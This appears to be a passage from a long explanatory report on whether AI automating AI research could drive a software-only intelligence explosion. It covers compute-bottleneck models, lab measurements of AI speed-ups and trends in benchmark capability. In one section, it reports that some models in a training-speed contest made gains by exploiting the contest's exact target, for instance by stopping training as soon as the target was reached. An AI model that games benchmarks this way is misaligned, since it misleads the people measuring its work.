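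Most of Moshi's runs were small, and 13 per cent of them used 89 per cent of the compute. AI researchers could therefore run many more small tests on the same chips, but not many more large ones. New ideas also took more compute to develop than familiar ones, relative to the final run. Moshi's language model, a fairly standard design, took about 6.5 times as much compute in total as its final run, while the main speech model took about 40 times as much as its own. An intelligence explosion that relied on new kinds of AI might need more experiments for each success than one that refined existing methods.

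If the stock of chips is fixed, AI systems doing research also compete with their own experiments for compute. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

### How fixed compute limits extra researchers

In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson calls the need for experiments the best objection to a software-only explosion. He analyses it with a formula that economists use for production with two inputs, the CES function (for "constant elasticity of substitution"):

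research effort = [α × E^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

E is experimental compute and L is research labour, both measured relative to today, so each starts at 1. The weight α (alpha) reflects how important compute is relative to labour. The exponent ρ (rho) determines how easily compute and labour can replace each other, and the elasticity of substitution is 1 ÷ (1 − ρ).

If ρ is above zero, compute and labour are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for a shortage of compute. If ρ is below zero, they are complements, and fixed compute puts a ceiling on research effort. If ρ is exactly zero, the formula becomes E^α × L^(1−α), which economists call Cobb–Douglas. Research effort then has no ceiling, but each extra researcher adds less than the one before.

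Suppose the weights are equal (α = 0.5), ρ is −0.2, and a lab keeps its compute at 1 while its labour grows without limit. L^−0.2 then shrinks towards zero, and research effort approaches

0.5^(1/−0.2) = 0.5^−5 = 32

Davidson treats research effort as the speed of software progress, so progress could be at most 32 times as fast as today. The table shows the speed for other values of ρ and for smaller increases in labour.

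| Increase in research labour | ρ = 0 | ρ = −0.1 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.2 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 100 times | 10 | 7.7 | 6.0 | 3.9 |
| 1,000 times | 32 | 18 | 10 | 4.9 |
| 1 million times | 1,000 | 109 | 24 | 5.6 |
| Unlimited | No limit | 1,024 | 32 | 5.7 |

Chan and colleagues' figures for an automated lab imply roughly a thousandfold increase in researchers. If ρ is −0.2, that increase would immediately make progress about ten times as fast.

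Progress would probably not keep accelerating, though. At the start, with equal weights, 1 per cent more labour adds 0.5 per cent to research effort. After labour has grown a thousandfold, another 1 per cent adds only 0.2 per cent. For progress to accelerate at that point, the returns to research, r, would have to be above 5, or above 3 if ρ were −0.1. Almost all estimates of r are lower than these thresholds, so in this version of the model, fixed compute stops the acceleration long before progress reaches its maximum speed.

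Estimates of ρ from the wider economy run from about −1.2 to −0.15. Epoch AI researchers used an elasticity of 0.7 from American manufacturing, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4 and a maximum speed of less than six times today's. Davidson doubts that such figures apply to AI research. They typically come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, whereas an explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be closer to zero, perhaps because firms need time to reorganise around whichever input has become plentiful, which AI researchers might do in days.

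He also considers what a lab could do with unlimited superhuman labour, such as redesigning every experiment and stopping bad ones early. Nobody has observed such a lab, so his estimate is a judgement. He finds a maximum speed below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, so he puts ρ between −0.2 and 0.

### What labs' spending suggests

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates the elasticity of substitution from AI labs' behaviour. It uses 27 yearly observations of staff, pay and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

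Over this period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers. If the price of compute halves relative to wages, a lab with an elasticity of 1 buys twice as much compute per researcher and splits its budget as before. With an elasticity of zero, it buys no more compute per researcher, because the extra would be useless without extra people. With Whitfill and Wu's estimate of 2.58, it buys six times as much, which suggests that compute and labour are strong substitutes.

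A second model replaces compute with the number of experiments a lab can run near the size of its largest models. Frontier models grew so fast that each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though chips became cheaper. Labs still spent a growing share of their budgets on experiments, as would be expected if researchers could not replace them. The estimated elasticity of substitution between labour and experiments was −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, the two are perfect complements, and extra researchers achieve nothing without more experiments.

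Whitfill and Wu also worked out when a fully automated lab with fixed chips would have an explosion. In the Jones model's terms, the conditions are:

| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | r is above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | r × labour's weight is above 1 |
| Below 1 | β is below zero, so ideas get easier to find as software improves |

They find the last condition fairly implausible, because if it held, a constant number of human researchers could set off an explosion.

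There is some reason to prefer the second model, because allowing for the size of frontier models changed the estimate completely, which should not have happened if raw compute were the right input. However, the second model depends on a very rough assumption. Whitfill and Wu had one report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every lab in every year, which meant assuming that the number of frontier-sized experiments never changed. For the Olmo models, by contrast, Morrison and colleagues report that development rose from about half of all compute in an earlier study to 82 per cent, or from about the same amount of compute as final training to 4.6 times as much.

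Cunningham and colleagues, whose paper Whitfill and Wu both helped write, call these findings inconclusive.

Ho and Whitfill use the middle case, in which the elasticity is 1, and again give compute two-thirds of the weight and labour one-third. If AI provides all the labour on fixed chips, doubling the workforce then has only a third of the effect on growth it would have if compute did not matter, so the effective return is r ÷ 3. Their central estimates of r for three fields of AI, between 1.2 and 1.9, fall to between 0.4 and 0.6. Even the r of 2.1 that follows from a tenfold yearly gain in efficiency would fall to 0.7.

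Eth and Davidson halved their range for r, which in effect gave compute a weight of one-half. Half of 2.1 is still just above 1, so the choice of weight can determine whether the model produces an explosion.

### When experiments get cheaper

So far, experimental compute has stayed fixed while AI labour has grown. Davidson objects that researchers need experiments, not compute itself. If software becomes twice as efficient, a lab can train a test model of a given capability with half the compute, so it can run twice as many experiments.

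This changes the mathematics. In the Jones model, with research effort in place of labour alone:

growth rate of A = constant × (research effort)^λ ÷ A^β

When efficiency, A, doubles, the lab can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments. In the CES formula, doubling both inputs doubles research effort for any value of ρ. Research effort is therefore proportional to A, and

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ−β)

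This is the same as the equation without experiments, so progress accelerates when r is above 1, even if labour and experiments are perfect complements. In Jones's original equation, the rate of improvement contains A^(1−β). If λ is 1, progress accelerates when this exponent is positive. Without cheaper experiments, the exponent would have to be above 1 if labour and experiments were perfect complements.

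The argument fails if useful experiments must use a fixed share of the final training run's compute. Suppose a lab has 1,000 units of compute for experiments and another 1,000 for its final run. If each test needs 10 units, the lab can run 100 tests. After efficiency doubles, a test model as capable as before needs only 5 units, so the lab could run 200 tests. But if a test is informative only when it uses at least 1 per cent of the final run's compute, each test still needs 10 units. The lab can then still run only 100 tests, though with more capable models.

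The lab could stop trying to train more capable models for a while and use the savings to reach the same capability with less and less compute. This would give it a larger AI workforce, which could work on smarter models later. But its experiments would keep shrinking, and it might miss methods that only help in large runs.

The argument also fails if efficiency grows unevenly. Running AI researchers mostly takes inference, while many of their experiments are training runs. If inference becomes ten times as efficient and training only twice as efficient, experiments become the scarcer input. The supply of researchers and experiments might grow more evenly if research moves towards generating and testing data, because those experiments also use a lot of inference.

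### Can small experiments replace large ones?

*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), from Epoch AI's newsletter, classifies past improvements by whether they already help in small models. Josephson's team surveyed the published designs of several model families and tested some improvements on a version of GPT-2 reduced to 165 million weights. Three improvements that help at any size (layer normalisation, rotary position embeddings and FlashAttention) together cut the compute needed by a factor of about 3.5. The Transformer cut it by a factor of 10 to 50 at large scale, and improvements that depend on scale in this way accounted for perhaps 99 per cent of the total gain.

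Some software improvements are hard to recognize in small experiments. One example is multi-query attention, a 2019 method that reduces the memory a model needs. Researchers first tested it mainly on small models, which had memory to spare, so its value was not obvious. It became important once models grew. Josephson concludes that the speed of an intelligence explosion would depend on how easily AI systems can find improvements that need a lot of compute to test.

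His team tested only one size of model, so the classification relied partly on the published literature. Nearly all the compute-dependent advances they found were the Transformer and its derivatives, which is a narrow basis for a general rule. An improvement that helps most at large scale may also still be detectable at small scale. Gundlach and colleagues, for example, saw the Transformer's growing advantage in runs that took little compute. A lab could notice such a trend by comparing methods at several small sizes.

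Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, tested how well small experiments predict the behavior of larger models. They fitted scaling laws, which relate a model's prediction error to its size and training data, to models with 4 million to 34 million weights, and checked the predictions on models with up to 268 million. The result depended mostly on how thoroughly they tuned settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. When they tried 4 combinations of settings at each model size, they could see no scaling law. With 64 combinations the law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate.

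Small models need an extensive search for good settings because few settings suit them. About 8 per cent of random combinations came close to the best result for the smallest model, compared with 28 per cent for one with 134 million weights. Researchers who skip the search may wrongly conclude that small experiments are useless. A model with 4 million weights trains in under an hour on one chip, so hundreds of trials are practical, and automated researchers could do this repetitive work.

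Lourie and colleagues used the method to decide where in a Transformer to put its normalisation layers, a question that once took the field years to settle. They correctly found that normalising earlier in each block works better as models grow. Because small errors compound in extrapolation, they recommend using small runs to understand how a method behaves as models grow, without relying on exact predictions of its performance. They also expect research on data to need different techniques. Their largest model was tiny compared with frontier models.

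Davidson argues from history that labs can manage with small experiments. Over the past decade, the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run fewer experiments near frontier size, yet software progress did not slow down. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading lab can now use hundreds of modern chips. Such a test is small compared with GPT-4's training run, but it is far larger than anything researchers could run a few years ago and may be big enough to show which methods will work at scale.

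Gundlach and colleagues found that larger final training runs can make software progress look steady even when researchers find few new methods. If so, the historical record is also weaker evidence for Davidson's argument.

Better extrapolation from small experiments may give only a one-time gain. If a lab learns to rely on tests a thousandth of the size, it can run a thousand times as many. Whitfill and Wu point out that if the improvement then stops, the condition for an explosion stays the same. To remove the limit, AI systems would have to keep finding ways to learn from smaller tests.

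### Would better researchers need fewer experiments?

Most economic estimates of ρ describe what happens when a firm hires more workers, not smarter or faster ones. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if everyone at a lab were as good as its best employee instead of its typical one. With ρ at −0.4 and equal weights, even unlimited labour could not produce a sixfold speed-up. If the guess is right, ρ must be closer to zero, but eight guesses are weak evidence.

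López-Rauhut and colleagues found from Moshi's logs that debugging and failed runs took almost 14 per cent of the compute. Avoiding all of them would let the lab do only about 16 per cent more other work. Design and tuning took 71 per cent, so better judgement about which designs to test could save far more.

OpenAI's 2024 spending gives a rough upper limit on how much compute better researchers could save on experiments. About 10 per cent of the spending went on final runs. If the researchers had known in advance exactly what would work, and the other 90 per cent had been unnecessary, the same money would have paid for about ten times as many final runs. Better researchers could gain more than this by thinking of better methods, but their savings on experiments would still be limited.

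Finally, Davidson argues that AI researchers need only one route that avoids the limit. The CES formula describes a process that stalls if either input runs short, whereas a lab could focus on whichever of better scaffolds, better data or small experiments needs the least compute. This makes a complete block less likely but doesn't guarantee acceleration, because the routes that need the least compute may also be the first to run out of large gains.

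Overall, Davidson very tentatively put the chance of gaining at least five orders of magnitude of effective compute within a year on fixed hardware at 10 to 40 per cent. Ho's estimate of 15 per cent for a gain of the same size falls within that range, so the two disagree less about the outcome than one would expect from their arguments.

### Are post-training experiments any easier?

The shift towards post-training would make compute less of a limit on research if post-training experiments were smaller, quicker or easier to extrapolate than pretraining ones. Josephson's team left post-training out of their analysis and expected it to behave differently. The best direct evidence comes from Morrison and colleagues' records of Olmo 3. The last column below shows the hours of development divided by the hours of final training.

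| Stage | Total chip-hours | Share spent on development | Development hours per final hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 4.07 million | 68% | 2.2 |
| Mid-training (a shorter stage on selected data) | 2.48 million | 97% | 39 |
| Imitation of good answers | 0.30 million | 93% | 13 |
| Training on preferred answers | 0.07 million | 97% | 34 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.41 million | 92% | 11 |

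Each full-sized post-training experiment used much less compute than a pretraining run. The final RL run for the 32-billion-weight reasoning model took about 96,000 chip-hours, compared with 1.05 million for its pretraining. A lab could therefore test about eleven RL recipes at full size with the compute for one pretraining run, without having to extrapolate from a smaller model. Similarly, in Moshi's records, all the runs that used more than five chip-years were in pretraining, while no fine-tuning run used more than one chip-month.

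But the Olmo team also needed far more experiments for each hour of final post-training. *Olmo 3* (2025) attributes this partly to the less developed theory of RL, which meant the team had to repeat its search for good settings for each base model. If this is generally true, labs have to redo part of their experimental work whenever they change base models.

RL experiments can also be slow. The final RL runs for the first 32-billion-weight reasoning model took about five days, and the team later continued its best run for another 21 days on 224 chips. The chips that updated the model spent about three-quarters of their time waiting for other chips to finish generating attempts. Adding chips did not fully solve this, because a few very long attempts could hold up the rest.

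Short RL tests can also be misleading. Khatri and colleagues compared recipes in runs of 3,500 to 4,000 chip-hours, because some became unstable in longer runs. They then tested the remaining recipes for 16,000 chip-hours. This worked well for stable recipes, but a test that stops at 4,000 hours will not reveal that a recipe fails at 10,000. It may also lead researchers to reject a recipe whose benefit appears only later, as the benefit of longer attempts did. Small models are poor substitutes too, because RL gets much less far with them.

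Post-training experiments therefore seem cheaper and often quicker, but their results aren't clearly easier to extrapolate. The cost advantage shrinks as labs use more RL. If RL takes as much compute as pretraining, as xAI reported for Grok 4, a full-sized RL experiment costs about as much as a full-sized pretraining one. Nobody has estimated ρ separately for post-training. Neither Olmo 3 nor Moshi is a frontier model.

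### How to measure the limit

Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they improve the software. If teams with little compute do almost as well as teams with a lot, compute does not limit research much. They also propose testing systematically whether methods that work in small runs still work in large ones, though only a few companies could extend that test to frontier scale.

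Cunningham and colleagues propose randomising both labour and compute. Doing this with human teams would be expensive, so they suggest using AI researchers instead. An even cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

Such a survey could distinguish between Whitfill and Wu's two models. With equal weights, doubling the researchers would make progress about 1.47 times as fast if the elasticity were 2.58, and no faster if it were zero. But the survey could not separate the values of ρ that Davidson and his critics argue about, because doubling the researchers would make progress 1.41 times as fast with ρ at 0, 1.40 times with −0.2 and 1.38 times with −0.4, and no manager could guess that precisely. With 100 times as many researchers, progress would be 10, 6.0 and 3.9 times as fast. A lab cannot hire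 100 times as many people for an experiment, but it could run one project with 10 AI researchers and a similar one with 1,000, using the same compute for trial runs in each.

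## How much are AI systems speeding up AI research now?

For progress to accelerate on a fixed supply of chips, AI must speed up research enough that each improvement brings the next one sooner. AI companies publish many figures on AI's contribution to research, but the figures measure four different things: the share of code that AI writes, the speed-up on a task, the speed-up of a whole research programme, and the growth in what new models can do.

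A made-up example shows how much the four measures can differ. A researcher used to spend half the week coding, and AI now writes 90 per cent of the code and makes coding four times as fast. The same work now takes 0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 4 = 0.625 of a week, so the researcher gets 1.6 times as much done. If labour and experimental compute matter equally and compute is fixed, software progress becomes about 1.3 times as fast (the square root of 1.6). If software supplies half of the growth in capability and new chips supply the rest, capability grows about 1.13 times as fast.

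### How much of the work AI does

At Anthropic, AI systems' share of approved code rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026, according to figures Chan and colleagues cite from the company's *When AI builds itself*. Each engineer also merged about eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024.

More code does not mean proportionally more research. Redwood Research guessed that even if AI wrote 90 per cent of the code, engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code of very little value. In July 2026, METR calculated what the eightfold increase in code would imply if each line were as useful as before. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, the standard Cobb–Douglas formula puts their total output at 8^0.5, or 2.83 times what it was. If each new line is worth only half as much as an old one,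 output is 4^0.5, or 2 times what it was.

Anthropic also tracks the share of research work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision. That share rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. This measure is more relevant to an intelligence explosion than a count of lines of code, but it has a similar weakness. If AI takes on extra work that nobody would have paid a person to do, its share rises even if the rest of the research goes no faster.

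By mid-August 2026, the coding agents used by OpenAI's researchers were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day of human work, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the time humans worked. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay. The agents still wrote very little high-level planning.

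These figures measure input. An agent that runs for eight hours may do more or less than a person does in a day. The hundredfold rise in the share of OpenAI's research compute going to internal coding is also hard to interpret without the starting share. It could be a rise from 0.01 to 1 per cent or from 0.5 to 50 per cent.

### Speed-ups on tasks

The most reliable way to measure a speed-up is to decide at random when people may use AI. METR did this in early 2025 with experienced open-source developers, who took 19 per cent longer on tasks when they could use AI tools. The tools have improved so much since then that the result is now mainly of historical interest.

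METR tried to repeat the experiment, but by then many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. The developers who would have gained most from AI were probably the most likely to refuse, which would make the measured speed-up too low. METR also reported in February 2026 that cutting pay from $150 to $50 an hour had changed who took part, and that it could not reliably time people who ran several agents at once. METR thought AI was probably speeding developers up more than it had a year earlier, but that its data was very weak evidence of how much.

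Most newer figures come from surveys. METR surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, and their median estimates of the gain from AI ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Anthropic's staff reported a gain of about four times in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities and risks. In the same document, only 4 of 18 people surveyed thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on its scaffold.

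People are poor judges of how much AI speeds up their own work. In May 2026, METR reviewed an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff and found that it provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and people had given badly calibrated answers to similar questions before. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

Records of actual work avoid some of these problems. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether its agents had succeeded at tasks researchers gave them, and found that success rates generally rose between January and July 2026. But someone had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. A researcher who has to keep checking on an agent saves less time than the success rate suggests.

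AI systems are also better at some research tasks than others. OpenAI reports that its agents are excellent at fixing problems with its research infrastructure, and one team has stopped holding help sessions for researchers. But Chan and colleagues point out that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. AI may be removing everyday delays while leaving the hardest bugs to people.

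Models' research judgement seems to be improving too. Anthropic compared models' choices of what to do next in a research project with those of human researchers. Mythos Preview's choices were better 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for Claude models released in 2025.

### AI systems working alone

A software-only explosion would eventually need AI systems that find improvements without help. Researchers have tested this ability on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors cut the time from about 45 minutes to less than 2.

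In July 2026, METR used the contest to measure what it calls an expenditure horizon, the budget at which people and an AI system achieve the same improvement. The AI system is better value than people only below this budget. Two leading contributors estimated that six of their improvements had taken about 140 hours and made training 9.8 per cent faster. From this and other evidence, METR estimated that people need roughly 16 hours, or $2,500, to achieve a 1 per cent improvement.

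METR then gave six models up to $10,000 each to improve a record from March 2026. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no gains that held up when METR retested their programs. The other four had expenditure horizons of $600 to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a gain of about 1.5 per cent, while GPT-5.5 gained about 1 per cent. Each gain was about the size of one or two typical human contributions.

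The contest's maintainer would have accepted roughly 70 per cent of the two best models' ideas, but called them "mostly fiddling with knobs". GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, most of them small changes to settings. The maintainer thought its best idea was a better way to load the training data. Some other gains came from exploiting the contest's exact target, for example by stopping training as soon as the model reached it, and would not help anyone train a different model.

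METR's researchers explain such results with an apple-picking model, which Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty published in 2026. In the model, possible improvements are apples at different heights. An AI system picks the low ones quickly and cheaply but can't reach the rest, while people pick more slowly but can reach higher. The AI therefore achieves more than people do on a small budget, but less on a large one. Running it a second time adds little, because the first run took most of the apples within its reach.

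If this is right, adding more copies of today's models would bring a brief burst of progress. The burst would continue only if the improvements they found produced a model that could get further than they can, which a 1.5 per cent gain in training speed would not do.

The exact horizons are uncertain. The horizon for Opus 4.8 is $14,400 if people need $10,000 to achieve a 1 per cent gain, but only $120 if they need $1,000. METR also thinks its set-up was wasteful, since experiments used 70 to 90 per cent of most runs' budgets. It tested AI systems alone, although people and AI together may do much better than either alone.

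Newer models got more impressive results in a later experiment. In Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, 18 models without internet access tried to reduce the number of training steps in another version of the contest. They started from a method that takes 3,290 steps, while the human record was 2,600. Anthropic's Fable 5 got down to 2,726, closing 82 per cent of the gap. Opus 4.8 closed 39 per cent and GPT-5.5 closed 8 per cent.

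Fable 5 closed about 41 per cent of the gap in one day and doubled that over the following week, so it did not quickly run out of easy improvements. The stronger models found much the same ideas as the weaker ones but tested them better. They repeated experiments with borderline results, kept small gains that might add up, and retried failed ideas after the rest of the method had changed.

However, Prime Intellect's test was easier in one important way, because its models started well behind the human record, whereas METR's started close to the best method people had found. Nothing in the winning methods was fundamentally new, and the models may have read about similar ideas in training. Prime Intellect also continued only the most promising runs, which favours lucky ones. Fable 5 is clearly much better at this kind of research than models from a few months earlier, but the experiment does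 not show how far it could improve on the human record.

The contest also offers some evidence about compute bottlenecks and diminishing returns. One contributor told METR that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute", and each contributor had spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on compute. METR also found that a 1 per cent improvement took people about as much effort when training took 1.5 minutes as when it took 3. In the Jones model, this would make β close to zero and r very high. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range, and frontier labs cannot test their ideas in two-minute training runs.

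### The speed-up of a research programme

Nobody has compared a lab that uses AI with an otherwise identical lab that does not, so estimates for whole research programmes depend on assumptions about how speed-ups on individual tasks combine. OpenAI warns that the tasks hardest to automate will take a growing share of researchers' effort and become the bottleneck. Experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026, but the company's compute had also grown a lot.

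Anthropic and Greenblatt disagree about how much higher productivity speeds up overall progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling its overall progress would take a productivity gain about ten times larger than the one it had observed, or roughly fortyfold if the observed gain was fourfold. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt guesses that making researchers work five times as fast would be enough. He thinks the AI Futures Project's model implies they would have to work around eight times as fast.

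If progress rises as a fixed power of labour, a fourfold gain would make progress 1.3 times as fast on Anthropic's estimate, 1.6 times on the AI Futures Project's and 1.8 times on Greenblatt's. So even if the self-reported figure is accurate, it is unclear whether AI has sped up the whole programme a little or a lot.

### Has growth in capability accelerated?

The fourth measure avoids this problem because it is based on results. METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data on benchmarks, compute, staff and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

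The main evidence was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR estimated growth on this index since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave 1.1 to 2.9 times. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4 times. Anthropic may have understated its earlier scores, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

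Epoch AI's newest scores also point to faster growth. Its brief of 11 November 2026 gives Anthropic's Fable 5.2 a record score of 174. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, one of the leading models a year earlier, scored 154 in Epoch AI's data. If both scores are on the same version of the scale, the gain was 20 points in a year, about 1.4 times the earlier trend of 14 points a year. That ratio matches METR's figure for all developers. But Gemini's score is uncertain by several points in either direction, and one strong release can change a one-year comparison considerably.

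The choice of starting date matters as much. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives Anthropic's estimates of its trend around the release of Mythos Preview. If the faster trend begins with Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose by a factor of 1.86, from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. If it begins with Opus 4.6, growth rose by a factor of more than four, from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year. The trend starting with Opus 4.6 covers only about two months, so it mostly measures one jump.

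An acceleration could also have other causes. Mythos Preview was probably larger than its predecessors, so part of its jump may have come from extra compute. Todd considers chance as another explanation in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Progress has accelerated before without automated research. Epoch AI found that the best ECI scores began to rise nearly twice as fast in April 2024, around when reasoning models and RL took off. Nine months later, AI was still writing only a few per cent of Anthropic's code, so it is very unlikely to have caused that change.

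METR tried to separate these causes. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If the rate of progress has doubled, this estimate implies that without AI's help it would be about 1.2 times the old rate.

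Outsiders cannot check that judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence could be interpreted in several ways.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that research compute matters as well as training compute. When AI makes researchers more productive, a lab has good reason to buy more compute for their experiments. He uses a model of Greenblatt's in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. Doubling both inputs doubles the rate of progress, while doubling labour alone multiplies it by only 2^0.55, or about 1.46. After accounting for the added research compute, Tadepalli estimates that AI is responsible for less than 50 per cent of Anthropic's acceleration.

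His objection matters especially for a software-only explosion, in which a lab could not buy the extra compute. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year, but Anthropic's supply of chips is still growing.

Anthropic's own statements have moved towards METR's estimate. In August 2026 it told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic considered it plausible in the private version of the same document that the true figure was above 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that by November Anthropic was telling investors it might "imminently" reach its threshold for dramatic acceleration, a doubling that AI plausibly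 caused. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already reached that threshold.

### Is the feedback strong enough?

Even a real doubling would not prove that progress could keep accelerating by itself. Cunningham and colleagues tested whether it could in September 2026, using a condition that multiplies three factors: the return to research, how strongly research effort responds to capability, and how strongly capability responds to software efficiency. They measured capability in ECI points.

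Across many models, the ECI rises by about 6.5 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of training compute, or about 4.5 points per doubling. One extra point, the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, therefore takes about 15 per cent more effective compute (1 ÷ 6.5). If r is 1, raising efficiency by 15 per cent takes about 15 per cent more research effort, so the loop sustains itself only if a model that scores one point higher makes research at least 15 per cent more productive.

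To estimate the actual gain, they compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. At that time there was no clear evidence that AI sped up engineering at all. If productivity has since risen fourfold, as Anthropic's staff reported, the average gain is about 9 per cent per point (1.09^16 ≈ 4). That is well below 15 per cent, which would have required productivity to rise more than ninefold.

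The result depends heavily on the rate of software progress. If research effort still triples every year, Ho's estimate of a tenfold gain in efficiency raises r from 1 to 2.1, and the threshold falls to 1 ÷ (2.1 × 6.5), or about 7 per cent, which the same 9 per cent gain would exceed. The last column below shows the threshold if half of the software gains needed larger training runs, which would halve r.

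| Efficiency gain per year | r | Productivity gain needed per ECI point | If half the gains needed larger runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.6 | 24% | 49% |
| 3 times | 1.0 | 15% | 31% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% | 15% |
| 50 times | 3.6 | 4% | 9% |

The third row does not show that an explosion has begun. The 9 per cent figure depends on a self-reported fourfold gain that is probably too high. If the true gain was twofold, at the top of METR's survey range, the figure falls to about 4 per cent per point. The fourfold gain also applies to people's work, whereas research effort includes compute. If labour has a weight of one-third, that gain raises research effort only 1.6 times, or about 3 per cent per point. Research effort may have grown faster too. If it also grew tenfold a year, r would be back at 1 and the threshold at 15 per cent.

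But the original calculation doesn't rule out self-sustaining acceleration either, because it averages over 16 points and the gain per point has probably been rising. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last 4, the average would still be 9 per cent, but each of the last 4 points would have added about 19 per cent, which is above even the higher threshold. The 16 points may also be the wrong distance, because the staff were describing Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8.

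A second method starts from spending. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from older research that a one-point gain on the ECI is worth as much as running roughly 15 to 30 per cent more copies of a model. Multiplying this by the share of the research budget spent on running AI gives the effect on research effort. That share would have to be between half and all of the budget to reach the 15 per cent threshold, and between a quarter and a half to reach the 7 per cent threshold. The share was probably tiny until recently, but OpenAI's hundredfold increase suggests that it is growing fast.

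### What labs could publish

AI companies have most of the missing numbers. Cunningham and colleagues list the three that would be most useful: how fast software efficiency is growing, how labs divide their research budgets among people, data, experiments and running AI, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Measuring efficiency at several training scales would also show how much of the progress depends on larger runs.

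Labs could measure the least certain factor directly with a randomised trial. They could give some research teams a newer model and others an older one that scores a few points lower, then compare how much each team improves the software with the same compute. This would measure the gain from a better model, whereas most existing studies compare AI with no AI. The trial would need many teams, because a difference of 7 or 15 per cent is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in research.

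OpenAI says AI companies, including itself, should be required to publicly track their progress towards automated research. Companies may still want to keep the most useful figures secret, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's evidence to avoid helping competitors. Chan and colleagues suggest governments could require companies to report standard figures to regulators and independent auditors, who would not have to publish them.

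## Would faster AI research produce AI that is better at everything else?

An AI system can speed up AI research without being much good at other work. It has to find better training methods, data and code, but it doesn't have to run a hospital or negotiate a contract. In a software-only explosion, AI could therefore improve AI software faster and faster while its usefulness outside AI research grew no faster than before.

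### Narrow and broad capability

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capability, which helps improve algorithms, from broad capability, which helps with economic work in general. Only narrow capability feeds back into research, so their condition for self-sustaining acceleration in software does not include broad capability.

Whether broad capability accelerates too depends on the passthrough, the percentage by which broad capability rises when software efficiency rises by 1 per cent. If the passthrough stays constant, broad capability accelerates whenever software does. If it falls, broad capability accelerates only when software progress speeds up enough to outweigh the fall.

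In the earlier example with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, each doubling of efficiency raised the growth rate of software by about 15 per cent. Suppose the passthrough starts at 1 and falls by a fifth with each doubling. The table shows growth rates relative to the start.

| Doublings of software efficiency | Growth rate of software efficiency | Passthrough | Growth rate of broad capability |
|---|---|---|---|
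| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.15 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 1.52 | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 2.00 | 0.33 | 0.66 |
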